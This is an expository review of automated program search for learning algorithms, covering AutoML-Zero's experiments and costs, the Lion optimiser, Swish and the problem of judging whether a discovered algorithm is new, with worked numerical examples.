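# Whether Open-Ended Program Search Can Discover New Learning Algorithms

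## What does it mean to search for a learning algorithm?

In program search for learning algorithms, a computer generates many small programs, tests how well each one learns from data, and keeps and varies the best. People ordinarily write the learning procedure and the computer carries it out, but here the computer has to find the procedure. Attempts go back to the 1980s. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) described an influential Google experiment in which a search began with empty programs and basic mathematical operations and arrived at small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, a standard method. Researchers still disagree about whether such a search can find new learning algorithms.

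A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses data or experience to produce a better predictor or a better policy (a rule for choosing actions). It includes the model, which is the form the predictor takes; the initialisation, which sets the model's starting values; and the update rule, which changes those values in response to data. Some definitions are narrower. Yao (1999), in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks*, treats the rule that updates a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) as the essence of a learning algorithm. Real and colleagues also include the model and its starting values. The difference matters because a search that must also find the model has far more to get right.

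### A worked example

Suppose the task is to predict a taxi fare from the length of the trip, and the true fare is £2 per kilometre. The model is a simple linear regression: the prediction equals w times the distance, where w is a single weight. The initialisation sets w to 0. For the update rule, take gradient descent. It needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually half the square of the error, where the error is the true fare minus the predicted one. The gradient is the slope of that measure as w changes, which works out as minus the error times the distance. Gradient descent moves w a short way against the slope:

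new w = old w + 0.1 × error × distance

The 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. Three trips give three updates.

| Trip | Distance (km) | True fare (£) | w before | Prediction | Error | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.92 | 2.76 | 3.24 | 1.892 |

For a new trip of 4 km, the model now predicts £7.57, where the right answer is £8. The rule does not contain the correct rate, £2 per km, and with other data the same few lines would approach a rate of £3 or £5. This distinguishes a learning algorithm from a program that already contains the answer.

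### From one algorithm to a space of programs

Real and colleagues write every candidate as a program with three parts: Setup runs once, Predict runs on each example, and Learn runs after the program receives the right answer. The taxi example fits this format:

```
Setup:    w = 0
          rate = 0.1
Predict:  prediction = w * distance
Learn:    error = fare - prediction
          step = error * rate
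          step = step * distance
          w = w + step
```

A search builds its programs from elementary operations called primitives. The example needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition. Real and colleagues chose 65 primitives, limited to what students typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives so that the search would have to construct any gradient itself.

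The search space is the set of all programs that the primitives and the format can express, and it grows very quickly with program length. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, give a rough formula: with F functions, V variables, A arguments per line and L lines, there are about F^L × V^(A×L) programs. With the 45 functions used in their search, and assuming five variables and two arguments per line, there are about 1.6 trillion four-line programs and 2.6 × 10^24 eight-line programs. Few of these programs are useful. Real and colleagues put the density of the space, meaning the share of programs that are good enough, at one in ten million for linear regression, even after they had limited the primitives and program length to those of the known solution.

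To rank candidates, a search needs a score, called fitness. In the taxi case, it could be the average error on trips held back from training, measured over several cities with different fares. If there were only one city, a program with "2" typed into it would get a perfect score. The search must also compute fitness many times, so researchers replace the task they care about with a proxy task, which is smaller and needs less computation. Real and colleagues compressed small photographs from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and in most of their experiments each program only had to distinguish two kinds of object. Together with careful engineering, this let them test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. Using a proxy can lead to meta-overfitting, which means selecting a learning algorithm that does well on the search tasks but not on new ones. Chen and colleagues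 observed this directly when fitness kept rising while performance on larger tasks, held back as a check, fell.

The simplest method is random search, which draws programs at random, tests them and keeps the best. Evolutionary search instead maintains a population of programs. In each cycle of the version that Real and colleagues used, the computer picks a handful of programs at random and copies the fittest. It usually makes one random change, called a mutation, to the copy, then adds the copy to the population and removes the oldest program. A mutation may insert or delete an instruction, alter one argument of an instruction, or randomize a whole part of the program.

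Evolution has an advantage over random search only where partial improvements, called stepping stones, exist. For example, a version of the taxi program without the line that multiplies the step by the distance brings w to 0.992 on the same three trips. This is poor, but better than leaving w at zero, so selection tends to keep the program, and inserting the missing line then completes the gradient. Random search cannot use stepping stones because it has to draw all four lines of Learn correctly at once.

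Any search also has a prior, which is the set of probabilities with which it proposes programs before testing them. One simple prior gives every instruction an equal chance of being drawn. In language-model-guided search, a language model writes or edits the candidates, so the prior depends on the kinds of programs the model tends to write. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes a search method in which no program runs for longer than its prior probability multiplied by the total search time, which makes the prior's effect on search time easy to calculate. If a good program needs one second of testing and has a prior probability of one in a million, the search takes about a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. With a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about 17 minutes.

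### Tuning, assembling and composing

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, covers several activities that are easy to confuse. The most modest is tuning, which keeps the algorithm fixed and searches for better settings, such as a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1. A more ambitious kind chooses among parts that experts have made. Neural architecture search, for instance, arranges ready-made network layers into new patterns. Composing a whole algorithm from elementary operations goes further, because the search has to build even the layers and the update rule. This allows more designs, though most of the additional ones are useless. In a blog post on *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) compare this approach to building a house from bricks and mortar, and architecture search to building one from prefabricated rooms.

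Ready-made parts make a search space so dense with good solutions that random search often does nearly as well as more sophisticated methods, as Real and colleagues point out. But they also limit what the search can find. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), a language model assembles programs from existing software libraries. Most of its candidates ran properly, but the libraries limited which programs it could build. The prompt also limited the search, since the model never used one installed component until the researchers mentioned it.

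The difference between tuning and program search is also measurable. Chen and colleagues searched for an optimiser, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes of the weights, starting from AdamW, a widely used, human-designed one. As a control, they let evolution change only AdamW's numerical constants and gave this search four times the computing power. The full search, which could rewrite the code, still reached clearly better fitness on the proxy task. Their project falls between assembling and composing because the primitives were simple mathematical functions, but the researchers supplied the neural network and its gradients ready-made.

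### Code and learned update rules

Searches also differ in the form of what they return. Lion, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues found, takes fewer than ten lines of code. It keeps a running average of past gradients, blends in the current one and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount, apart from a standard term that shrinks the weights. A person can read this code, discuss it and copy it into another system. The researchers had to clean up the raw output first, because about 70 per cent of the statements in the programs had no effect by the end of a search.

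A learned update rule, by contrast, consists of the weights of a neural network. *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) learned such a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. One network defined how a large population of agents should update themselves. Its weights started out random and were adjusted step by step in whatever direction made the agents perform better. The resulting rule matched or beat leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, but nobody can write it out as a short equation.

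Chen and colleagues prefer code because it is easier to analyse and transfer. They argue that optimisers stored in networks, typically trained on a few small tasks, struggle with much larger ones. DiscoRL weakens that argument, at least for reinforcement learning, because its rule also worked in unfamiliar environments and for agents larger than those used to discover it. Code has difficulties too. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that converting learned rules into short formulas scaled badly when a rule had many inputs or carried a memory from one step to the next. Learned update rules are not strictly program search, but they are its main competitor.

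### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Real and colleagues wanted to search "using little restriction on form", and a space with so few restrictions is often called open-ended. *AutoSOTA* (2026) uses the term this way for the entire source code of an existing research system, because its search may change any line. Such a space is open in form even though the search starts from expert work.

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds in the hope that complexity will emerge, use "open-ended" differently, to describe a process that keeps producing new things. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) take biological evolution as the model and note that people who build such systems usually have no particular problem in mind. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define the idea relative to an observer,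 who studies the first t products of a system and tries to predict product number T with loss ℓ(t, T), the size of the error. The system is novel if, for any fixed t and any later T, some still later T′ has a larger expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always improves the prediction, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t′ lies between t and T. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. Static on a television screen is not novel in this sense, because nothing new appears once the observer knows the statistics of the noise. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, since past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

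Neither property implies the other. AutoML-Zero searched a very permissive space but had a fixed target, accuracy on set tasks. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because its successive strategies kept surprising human players who had studied the earlier ones, even though the rules of Go are narrow and the aim never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) also uses the word for an unending process, in its case a growing archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. From here on, "open-ended" means having few restrictions on form, with a note wherever an author means the unending process.

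### Where the idea came from, and what is in dispute

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed systems that would evolve their own methods of learning, but conceded that the computers of the day were far too small. He later described the design as genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, applied to itself (Schmidhuber, 2017). Narrower experiments followed. In 1991 David Chalmers fixed the form of an update rule as a weighted sum and used a genetic algorithm to choose the coefficients. The result was close to the delta rule, the update in the taxi example. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994), in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, let the form vary as well. Their best rule looked like backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in networks with several layers, with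 one term cubed, and it outperformed backpropagation on their tasks. The network had four neurons, and the rules were built from the four operations of arithmetic. Google's 2020 work did not start by assuming a network or a gradient. Its main results were rediscoveries of existing algorithms and techniques. *RecRSI* (2026) traces the line from there to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which language models write the candidate programs.

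Researchers hold roughly three views on how far this can go. The first is that search has a low ceiling. Stanley and colleagues observed that even sophisticated evolutionary algorithms "run out of steam pretty fast". *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports new combinations of known mechanisms but no fundamentally new kind of update, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) attributes the ceiling to the search space, which people usually design. A second group expects more computing power to raise the ceiling. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation grows. Real and Liang, who admitted that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms", expected better hardware and more efficient search to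 improve the results. A third group hopes that better priors will take search further. Goldie and colleagues note that the search that produced Lion had to evaluate about 30,000 programs in a single run, while searches guided by language models typically test a few dozen. In their own experiments, searches guided by language models were effective as long as they started from a good algorithm.

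## What did search from elementary operations find, and at what cost?

AutoML-Zero is still the main test of whether a search can assemble a whole learning algorithm from elementary operations. Real and colleagues at Google ran the experiments in 2019, and a single run went through a trillion programs or more. They also measured how rare it is for a program to learn, which makes the work especially informative about how difficult the search is.

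### The format and the search

In the main experiment, the Setup, Predict and Learn parts of each program shared a small memory that started at zero and had room for 8 single numbers, 14 vectors (lists of numbers) and 3 matrices (tables of numbers). In training, the computer alternated Predict and Learn, one example at a time. Then, for validation, it ran Predict alone on new examples and recorded the accuracy. A program's fitness was its median accuracy over a set of tasks. The format has no built-in weights or model, so a program learns only if its Learn part leaves something in memory that makes Predict more accurate.

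The 65 primitives cover arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials and logarithms, vector and matrix algebra, and some statistics, including random draws. Each instruction applies one primitive to chosen memory addresses and writes the result to another. Setup and Predict could each hold up to 21 instructions, and Learn up to 45.

Each processor core evolved its own population of 100 programs, all initially empty. In each cycle, the computer copied the best of ten randomly drawn programs and mutated the copy 90% of the time. Mutations deleted instructions twice as often as they added them, to keep programs short. When a mutation changed a constant, it multiplied it by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and occasionally flipped its sign.

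### How rare are programs that learn?

The researchers measured the density of acceptable programs by running random search on simple regression tasks, each with eight inputs and 1,000 training examples. A program was acceptable if its error was lower than that of a hand-written regressor trained by gradient descent. On purely linear data, one program in 10^7 was acceptable, as mentioned earlier. They also tried data with an added constant, and varied whether the search had to find the whole program or only its Learn part. Even on tasks this trivial, acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10^12. At 10,000 programs per second, a single core would need about three years to find one.

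Evolution did better than random search, and its advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. On linear data, it found acceptable programs five times as often. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs, and about one run in 200 succeeded. The same number of random draws would succeed about one time in 1,000. Real and colleagues reported in their blog post that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster on the harder searches, which they attribute to the stepping stones. The measured ratios probably understate evolution's advantage, since the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run.

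### Rediscovering a neural network

Random search found nothing once the data were nonlinear. To make sure a solution existed, Real and colleagues generated the data with "teacher" networks, fixed networks with random weights, and used their outputs as the correct answers. For an input x of eight numbers, the teacher's output was u · max(0, Mx), where M is a random 8 × 8 matrix and u is a random vector.

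With a single teacher, evolution found the right prediction formula but wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants. This is the same shortcut as typing "2" into the taxi program. With 100 teachers, each with its own weights, the shortcut no longer worked, and evolution arrived at a program that learns the weights. With clearer variable names, it reads:

```
Setup:    W = very small random matrix
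          rate = 4.1
          u = small random vector
Predict:  h = W · x
          a = max(0, h)
          prediction = u · a
Learn:    active = 1 where h is positive, otherwise 0
          error = answer - prediction
          step = error * rate
          du = step * active
          dh = du * u
          dW = outer product of dh and x
          W = W + dW
          u = u + du
```

Predict is a two-layer network. The first layer computes the hidden units h and sets any negative ones to zero. The second layer sums them, weighted by u. Learn then works backwards from the error.

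For example, suppose there is one input, x = 2, and two hidden units, with first-layer weights of 0.25 and −0.3 and second-layer weights of 2 and 1. The hidden units come to 0.5 and −0.6, the negative value is set to zero, and the prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 3 and the learning rate is 0.05, the error is 2 and the step is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The second unit's weights don't change because it was inactive. For the first unit, the program adds 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 to the first-layer weight (the step times the second-layer weight times the input) and 0.1 to the second-layer weight. These weights are now 0.65 and 2.1, and the prediction rises to 2.73.

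The change of 0.4 exactly matches backpropagation. The central idea is in the line that computes dh, which sends the error back through the second-layer weights to find how much each hidden unit contributed to it. The change to the second layer is approximate. The true gradient would multiply the step by the unit's value, 0.5, and so add 0.05, but the evolved program treats every active unit as if its value were 1. The weight still moves in the right direction.

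The researchers allowed the search only 14 of the 65 primitives, all of which appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and fixed the number of instructions in each part of the program. They also used data generated by the kind of network the search was supposed to find. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can assemble backpropagation from suitable primitives, which is impressive because random search failed with the same ones. It gives little evidence about whether a search without these restrictions would find a neural network.

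### Searching on photographs

The next experiment removed most of this help. Each task was to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of objects. The ten classes make 45 pairs, and the researchers used 36 for the search and kept 9 for choosing among the results. Predict and Learn could now use 58 primitives and vary in length. The search ran for five days as 10,000 processes, each on its own core.

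The first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Evolution then produced a faulty version of gradient descent, soon corrected it, and went on to add refinements. In 13 of 20 such experiments, the best program was more accurate on the unseen pairs than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent.

They then moved the best program from the compressed images to the full-size ones and retuned its constants. (Some other evolved programs needed manual repairs before they would transfer.) For comparison, they tuned a linear model and a two-layer network with as much computing power as it had taken to discover and tune the evolved program. They also tested all three on pairs of classes from other image datasets.

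| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The CIFAR-10 result is reliable, since the gap of 1.84 percentage points is many times larger than the variation between repeats. The program also did better on the other collections, which suggests that it had not simply adapted to the search tasks. But guessing would score 50 per cent on these tasks, and a plain two-layer network was a weak baseline by the standards of 2020. The strongest image classifiers used techniques, such as convolution, that the format cannot express.

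The winning program combines four techniques. It makes two noisy copies of the input, a = x + n and b = x − n, where n is random noise. It then computes its output as aᵀWb, which multiplies the inputs with one another and so captures relations that a linear model misses. It scales every gradient to length one. It makes its predictions with the sum of all the weight matrices it has had during training, which amounts to averaging them. Removing the averaging lowered accuracy by 4.11 points, removing the multiplication by 1.46, removing the scaling by 1.20, and removing the noise by only 0.16. All four closely resemble techniques from earlier research.

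The averaging depends on validation running Predict but never Learn. Predict ends by replacing the current weights with the summed ones, and Learn begins by restoring the current ones. These steps cancel out during training, but during validation the summed weights stay in place. Nobody had provided a way for programs to distinguish training from validation, but evolution produced one that relies on the order in which the computer runs Predict and Learn.

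### Adapting to the task

In a third set of experiments, the researchers tested whether the search would produce different algorithms for different conditions. To save computing time, they started from the rediscovered neural network and used 1,000 processes. They ran 30 searches under each condition and 30 control searches without it.

| Condition | Control | What evolved | Searches | Controls |
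|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples | 800 examples | Random noise in the hidden units | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | A learning rate that falls during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes | Two classes | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Noise, which helps prevent a network from memorising a small set of examples, emerged only when examples were few. A falling learning rate emerged in every search where training was short, and it lets a network take large steps early and then settle quickly. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper because the controls rule out a lucky find.

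The search found learning-rate decay, a familiar technique, in an unusual form. People usually write such a schedule as an explicit formula, but in one program Learn replaces the rate with its own arctangent at every step, which always makes it slightly smaller. Over the 8,000 training steps, the rate falls from 0.37 to about 0.014. The researchers could not explain why the third change helped.

### How many programs did the search try?

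The paper gives no total for the number of programs evaluated in the CIFAR-10 search, but a rough estimate is 10^13 per run. Running 10,000 cores for five days provides 4.3 × 10^9 core-seconds. At the stated speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, one run would evaluate between 0.9 × 10^13 and 4.3 × 10^13 programs.

In smaller experiments described in the paper's supplement, each core performed 100 billion training steps in about 12 hours, where a step means processing one example. At that speed, a five-day run on 10,000 cores could perform 10^16 steps, or about 1,000 for each of 10^13 programs. Fully training a program took between 800 and 80,000 steps, depending on the core's tasks, so the estimate of 10^13 programs can hold only if most of them received much less than full training.

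The software kept a cache of earlier results and reused the score of any program that behaved exactly like a previous one, which made the search about four times faster. It also stopped training programs that fell behind most of the population, which made the search about five times faster again. However, a third of the cores worked with 256 inputs, compared with only 16 in the timing experiments, so those cores must have been slower. The estimate of 10^13 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

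The researchers' own figure is smaller. Real, Liang and colleagues wrote that "a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms" (10^12) in their entry for the Humies, a competition for results from evolutionary computation that match human work. The two numbers would roughly agree if the trillion excludes programs whose scores came from the cache. A range of 10^12 to 10^13 programs per run seems reasonable.

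One run comes to 50,000 core-days of processor time, or about 137 years on a single core. If all 20 runs used the full set-up, the total was about 2,700 core-years. The search produced a classifier that beat a simple network by less than two points, using techniques that people already knew.

A smaller search would have found even less. Real and colleagues tested a simplified version, limited to the primitives of a neural network, and counted how often a run produced a program more accurate than a plain network. This happened in 53 per cent of runs with 1,000 processes, 10 per cent with 100, and none with 10. Basic evolution failed every time, even with 1,000 processes. The successes depended on adding the cache, early stopping, the exchange of programs between processes, and a second set of images, of handwritten digits, for half of the processes.

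The researchers made modest claims for these results. In a blog post, they called the project "preliminary work" that required "significant compute". In their Humies entry, they claimed rediscovery, applying under the criterion for matching something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it, and gave gradient descent and linear regression as examples. They hoped that a search space with less human bias would eventually lead to new concepts, and presented their experiments as a first step.

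### Repeats and extensions

No one appears to have published a repeat of the CIFAR-10 search at a larger scale. One likely reason is that this kind of search is hard to speed up on graphics processors, the chips behind most recent progress in AI. These chips are fastest when they perform the same operations on many pieces of data at once, but in a program search every candidate performs different operations. Goldie and colleagues left direct program search out of their experiments for this reason, and because testing a candidate for reinforcement learning usually requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

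The closest thing to a replication is *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023), from the same group at Google. It reused the search space of the CIFAR-10 experiment to study the cache. Its method runs each program on about ten training and ten validation examples, condenses the errors into a single number, and treats programs with the same number as equivalent, even if their code differs. More than half of the candidates in every experiment were repeats, so the original search probably tried far fewer different programs than its total count suggests. The cache made the search faster, and the gain held up on unseen data, which the 2020 paper had not checked. The study confirms that the search works a second time, although it examined efficiency and not the algorithms the search found.

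*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) extended the method more directly, evolving programs to control a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep walking when one of its legs suddenly failed. The program received no reward or correct answer while it ran, so it had to detect the failure from the robot's movements. Evolution could also create up to six functions for the main program to call. Only one of 20 runs with such functions produced a controller that could cope with the loss of any leg, and no run without them did. Both kinds of neural network trained for comparison failed, though the researchers had to stop training them after a million trials.

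Kelly and colleagues could fully analyse a simpler case, balancing a pole on a moving cart while the physics changed. Evolution produced a controller with four lines of calculation and 11 adjustable numbers. It was equivalent to a small linear recurrent network, and also to a generalised form of the PID controller, a standard device in engineering. As in AutoML-Zero, the search had found something close to what people already used. A much larger neural network did at least as well as the evolved controller when the physics changed gradually, but worse when it changed suddenly.

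The search that found Lion, the optimiser described earlier, started from AdamW instead of an empty program. Chen and colleagues chose this starting point because good programs were so rare. The best of two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW, even on a proxy task that needed little compute. Scoring one candidate could also take up to 20 minutes on a specialised chip, compared with less than a thousandth of a second in AutoML-Zero. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days, but it produced an optimiser that was useful for training large, modern networks.

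*AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023) returned to starting from empty programs, but it searched for short ways to calculate functions such as 2^x using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, not for learning algorithms. The searches typically used between 100 and 10,000 processes for one to four days, a scale similar to AutoML-Zero's or smaller. One resulting program calculates the exponential function to 14 significant figures in ten operations. It is more than a million times as accurate as any earlier method of that length, and the researchers proved tight limits on its error.

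Mathematicians have studied the exponential function for centuries, so this is strong evidence that evolution from empty code can find something new. But the problem was much more favourable to search than learning is. The computer could compare each candidate directly with known correct values, and a separate optimisation method set the constants, so evolution only had to find the structure of a very short program. A learning algorithm has to be trained before it can be scored, and its score depends on which data it happens to receive.

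## How can anyone tell that a discovered algorithm is new?

AutoNumerics-Zero's novelty was fairly easy to check, because anyone can count a program's operations and measure its error. The novelty of a learning algorithm is harder to judge, because the algorithm may differ from earlier ones in its code, its predictions or the idea behind it, and it may differ in one of these ways but not the others.

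### Seven tests

Claims of novelty usually rest on one or more of the following tests.

| Test | What it asks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the program's text differ from that of known programs? | Reordering two lines is enough to pass |
| Behaviour | Does it make different predictions after training on the same data? | Changing the learning rate is enough to pass |
| Mechanism | Does it learn by a different principle? | The answer depends on how broadly one describes the principle |
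| Publication | Had nobody described it before? | Earlier work may use another name |
| Performance | Does it beat well-tuned alternatives? | An old algorithm can win on a new task |
| Use | Have other people adopted it? | Publicity and convenience also affect adoption |
| Independence | Did the search find it without getting the idea from people? | Rediscoveries pass |

These tests give conflicting results even for the neural network that AutoML-Zero rediscovered. Its code matched no textbook version, and its behaviour was slightly unusual because it updated the second layer only approximately. But it fails the tests of mechanism and publication, since people had used backpropagation for decades. The result on independence is mixed. The researchers gave the search no gradient, but they limited it to the primitives of such a network.

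In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem alone is creative only in the psychological sense. The nearest machine equivalent is a search that starts from empty programs and rediscovers a known algorithm. The rediscovery adds nothing to human knowledge, but it suggests that the search could find a good algorithm that people have missed. When a language model writes the candidate programs, it is hard to establish that an idea is new even to the model, because the training data may have included it.

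John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, and his colleagues proposed eight criteria for calling a machine's result "human-competitive", and the Humies competition adopted them. A result has to meet only one, such as matching a patented invention, equaling a result that a journal once accepted as new, solving a problem of indisputable difficulty, or performing competitively in a contest against people. Most of the criteria do not require novelty. The one that requires it most strictly is that the result merit publication as new science even if nobody knew that a machine had produced it. Real and colleagues entered AutoML-Zero in the competition under a criterion that a rediscovery can satisfy, so the label "human-competitive" is weak evidence that an algorithm is new.

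### Why comparing code fails

Different programs can compute the same thing. The taxi program in the first section multiplies the error by the learning rate and then by the distance. Multiplying the rate by the distance first gives different code but the same update. So does adding a line whose result is never used, and evolved programs contain many such lines. For instance, the raw version of AutoML-Zero's best program fills a vector with random numbers during Setup and never reads it.

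No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. For any program P, one can write a program that prints 0 and stops, and another that runs P, ignores its output, and then prints 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly when P eventually stops. A procedure that could always recognise equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

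AutoML-Zero's programs have no loops and always stop, so this argument does not apply to them directly. But they may contain sines, exponentials and absolute values. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can always tell whether two formulas built from these functions, ordinary arithmetic and a few constants agree everywhere. Computers round their numbers, so the possible inputs are finite, but there are still far too many to check, since a single example with eight 32-bit inputs can take about 10^77 values.

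Researchers compare two programs' outputs on a sample of inputs. This is very reliable for programs that only add, subtract and multiply, because they compute polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at a random point with probability at most d/N, if each input is equally likely to take any of N values. With degree 20 and a million values, one test has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of missing a difference.

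The cache in AutoML-Zero works on the same principle, but less reliably. It reduces the predictions each program makes after only ten training steps to a short code, or fingerprint. Two programs that differ only later, for example because one halves its learning rate after a thousand examples, will share a fingerprint. Two versions of the same algorithm can also have different fingerprints if they draw random numbers in a different order. These errors matter little when the aim is to save computing time, but a claim of novelty needs more evidence.

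Behaviour is also too sensitive a test. A taxi program with a learning rate of 0.2 makes different predictions from one with a rate of 0.1, yet nobody would call it a new algorithm. To find the mechanism, Real and colleagues first deleted instructions that could not affect the output. They then looked for code that had evolved repeatedly in separate runs, removed it to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted it into simpler programs to see whether accuracy rose. Some of their simplifications were approximate. The best program took the sine of the error, and they dropped this step because accuracy hardly changed without it. The sine of a small error is nearly equal to the error itself (the sine of 0.2 is 0.199).

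A search can also produce code that looks like a new mechanism but only supplies a useful constant. Some of the evolved programs used the length of a certain vector as the learning rate. That length happened to be a good value on the search tasks but not on larger inputs, so the code was not a new rule for adapting the rate to the data, though it could be mistaken for one. Real and colleagues had to find such cases by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

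### An audit of AutoML-Zero's best program

The program that won on photographs computes its output o from a and b, its two noisy copies of the input x, as

o = aᵀWb

where W is a matrix of weights. Without the noise, an input with two numbers gives

o = w₁₁x₁² + (w₁₂ + w₂₁)x₁x₂ + w₂₂x₂²

This is a linear model applied to products of pairs of inputs. Real and colleagues match it to *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a family of networks that multiply their inputs together. Statisticians had been fitting models with squares and products of inputs long before that paper.

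The earlier method that a program most resembles can depend on whether one checks its code or its description. In this program, each weight wᵢⱼ multiplies aᵢbⱼ, so the gradient step is g = δabᵀ, where the error δ is the correct label minus the predicted probability. Real and colleagues describe the program as using g/|g|, a step of length one, and cite Hazan and colleagues (2015) and Levy (2016), who studied normalised gradients in theory. Dividing by |g| = |δ||a||b| would cancel the size of the error and leave only its sign, but the raw code divides by the length of a product that does not contain the error. If the error is 0.2, the formula gives a step of length 1 and the code a step of about 0.2. This makes the program closer to normalised least mean squares, a signal-processing method from the 1960s that keeps the error and divides by the squared length of the input.

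Real and colleagues compare the program's summed weights, W′ = ΣWₜ over all training steps t, to the averaged perceptron of Collins (2002) and to the work of Polyak and Juditsky (1992). Polyak and Juditsky proved that averaging the successive weights of a gradient method improves its convergence. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of steps. With two classes, only the sign of the output determines the classification, so summing and averaging give the same classifications.

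The remaining feature is the noise, which Real and colleagues suspect prevents overfitting. Bishop had shown in 1995 that training with noisy inputs acts much like a standard penalty on complicated models. The raw code also multiplies the weights by their own standard deviation before each training prediction. Real and colleagues don't include this step in their list of notable features. They cite no precedent for it, but they also don't claim that it helps.

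Every important part therefore has a known precedent, and so does much of the combination. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, averaged the predictions of perceptrons that used products of inputs, and tested them on handwritten digits. Averaging and multiplication are also the two parts of AutoML-Zero's program whose removal reduced accuracy the most. The exact program may well be new, since few people would have combined these parts in this way. It passes the tests of code and behaviour, and it beat the two baselines, but it fails the test of mechanism. Real and colleagues themselves concluded that their framework could "discover commonly used algorithms from scratch".

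The learning rate calculated from the average weight, which evolved in the ten-class searches, is a better candidate for novelty. The researchers named no precedent for it. But it could still be acting as just another constant, if the average weight happens to give a suitable rate on those tasks. Until someone explains why it works or shows that it works on other tasks, there is little reason to call it a new principle.

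### Swish, Lion and DQNReg

Searches with more ready-made parts have produced results that people actually use. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le at Google looked for a replacement for max(0, x), the function that many networks apply to each hidden unit. Their search combined simple functions and scored each combination by training a small image classifier. The best result was

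f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

which they named Swish. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised the accuracy of one mobile-sized network by 0.9 percentage points. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had already described the formula with β = 1 in 2016, in a paper on a closely related function, and called it the SiLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had tested it in reinforcement learning early in 2017. A revised version of the Swish paper acknowledges the match.

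Swish thus fails the publication test, at least for β = 1, but passes the tests of performance and use. Many language models, including Meta's Llama family, use a variant of it. The search also provided evidence, which the earlier papers had not, that the function works well in large image networks. Showing that a neglected idea is good can matter as much as having the idea, but it is not the discovery of an algorithm. An activation function is in any case only one part of a model.

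Lion has a stronger claim. The optimiser works in three steps, where g is the current gradient and m a running average of past ones:

```
c = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g
w = w - rate * (sign(c) + decay * w)
m = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * g
```

Rprop, a training method from 1993, already used only the sign of the gradient. *signSGD* (Bernstein et al., 2018) studied a version called Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients. If Lion used the same value in both of its averages, instead of 0.9 in one and 0.99 in the other, it would be exactly Signum with weight decay (the term that shrinks the weights).

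Lion's two different constants do change its behaviour. Suppose the running average is 0.1 and a gradient of −1 arrives. Lion computes c = 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01 and reverses direction at once, but its stored average becomes 0.089, which still reflects the earlier trend. Signum with a constant of 0.99 would not reverse. With 0.9 it would reverse, but its stored average would become −0.01 and no longer reflect the trend. Chen and colleagues tested versions of Lion with equal constants, which performed worse.

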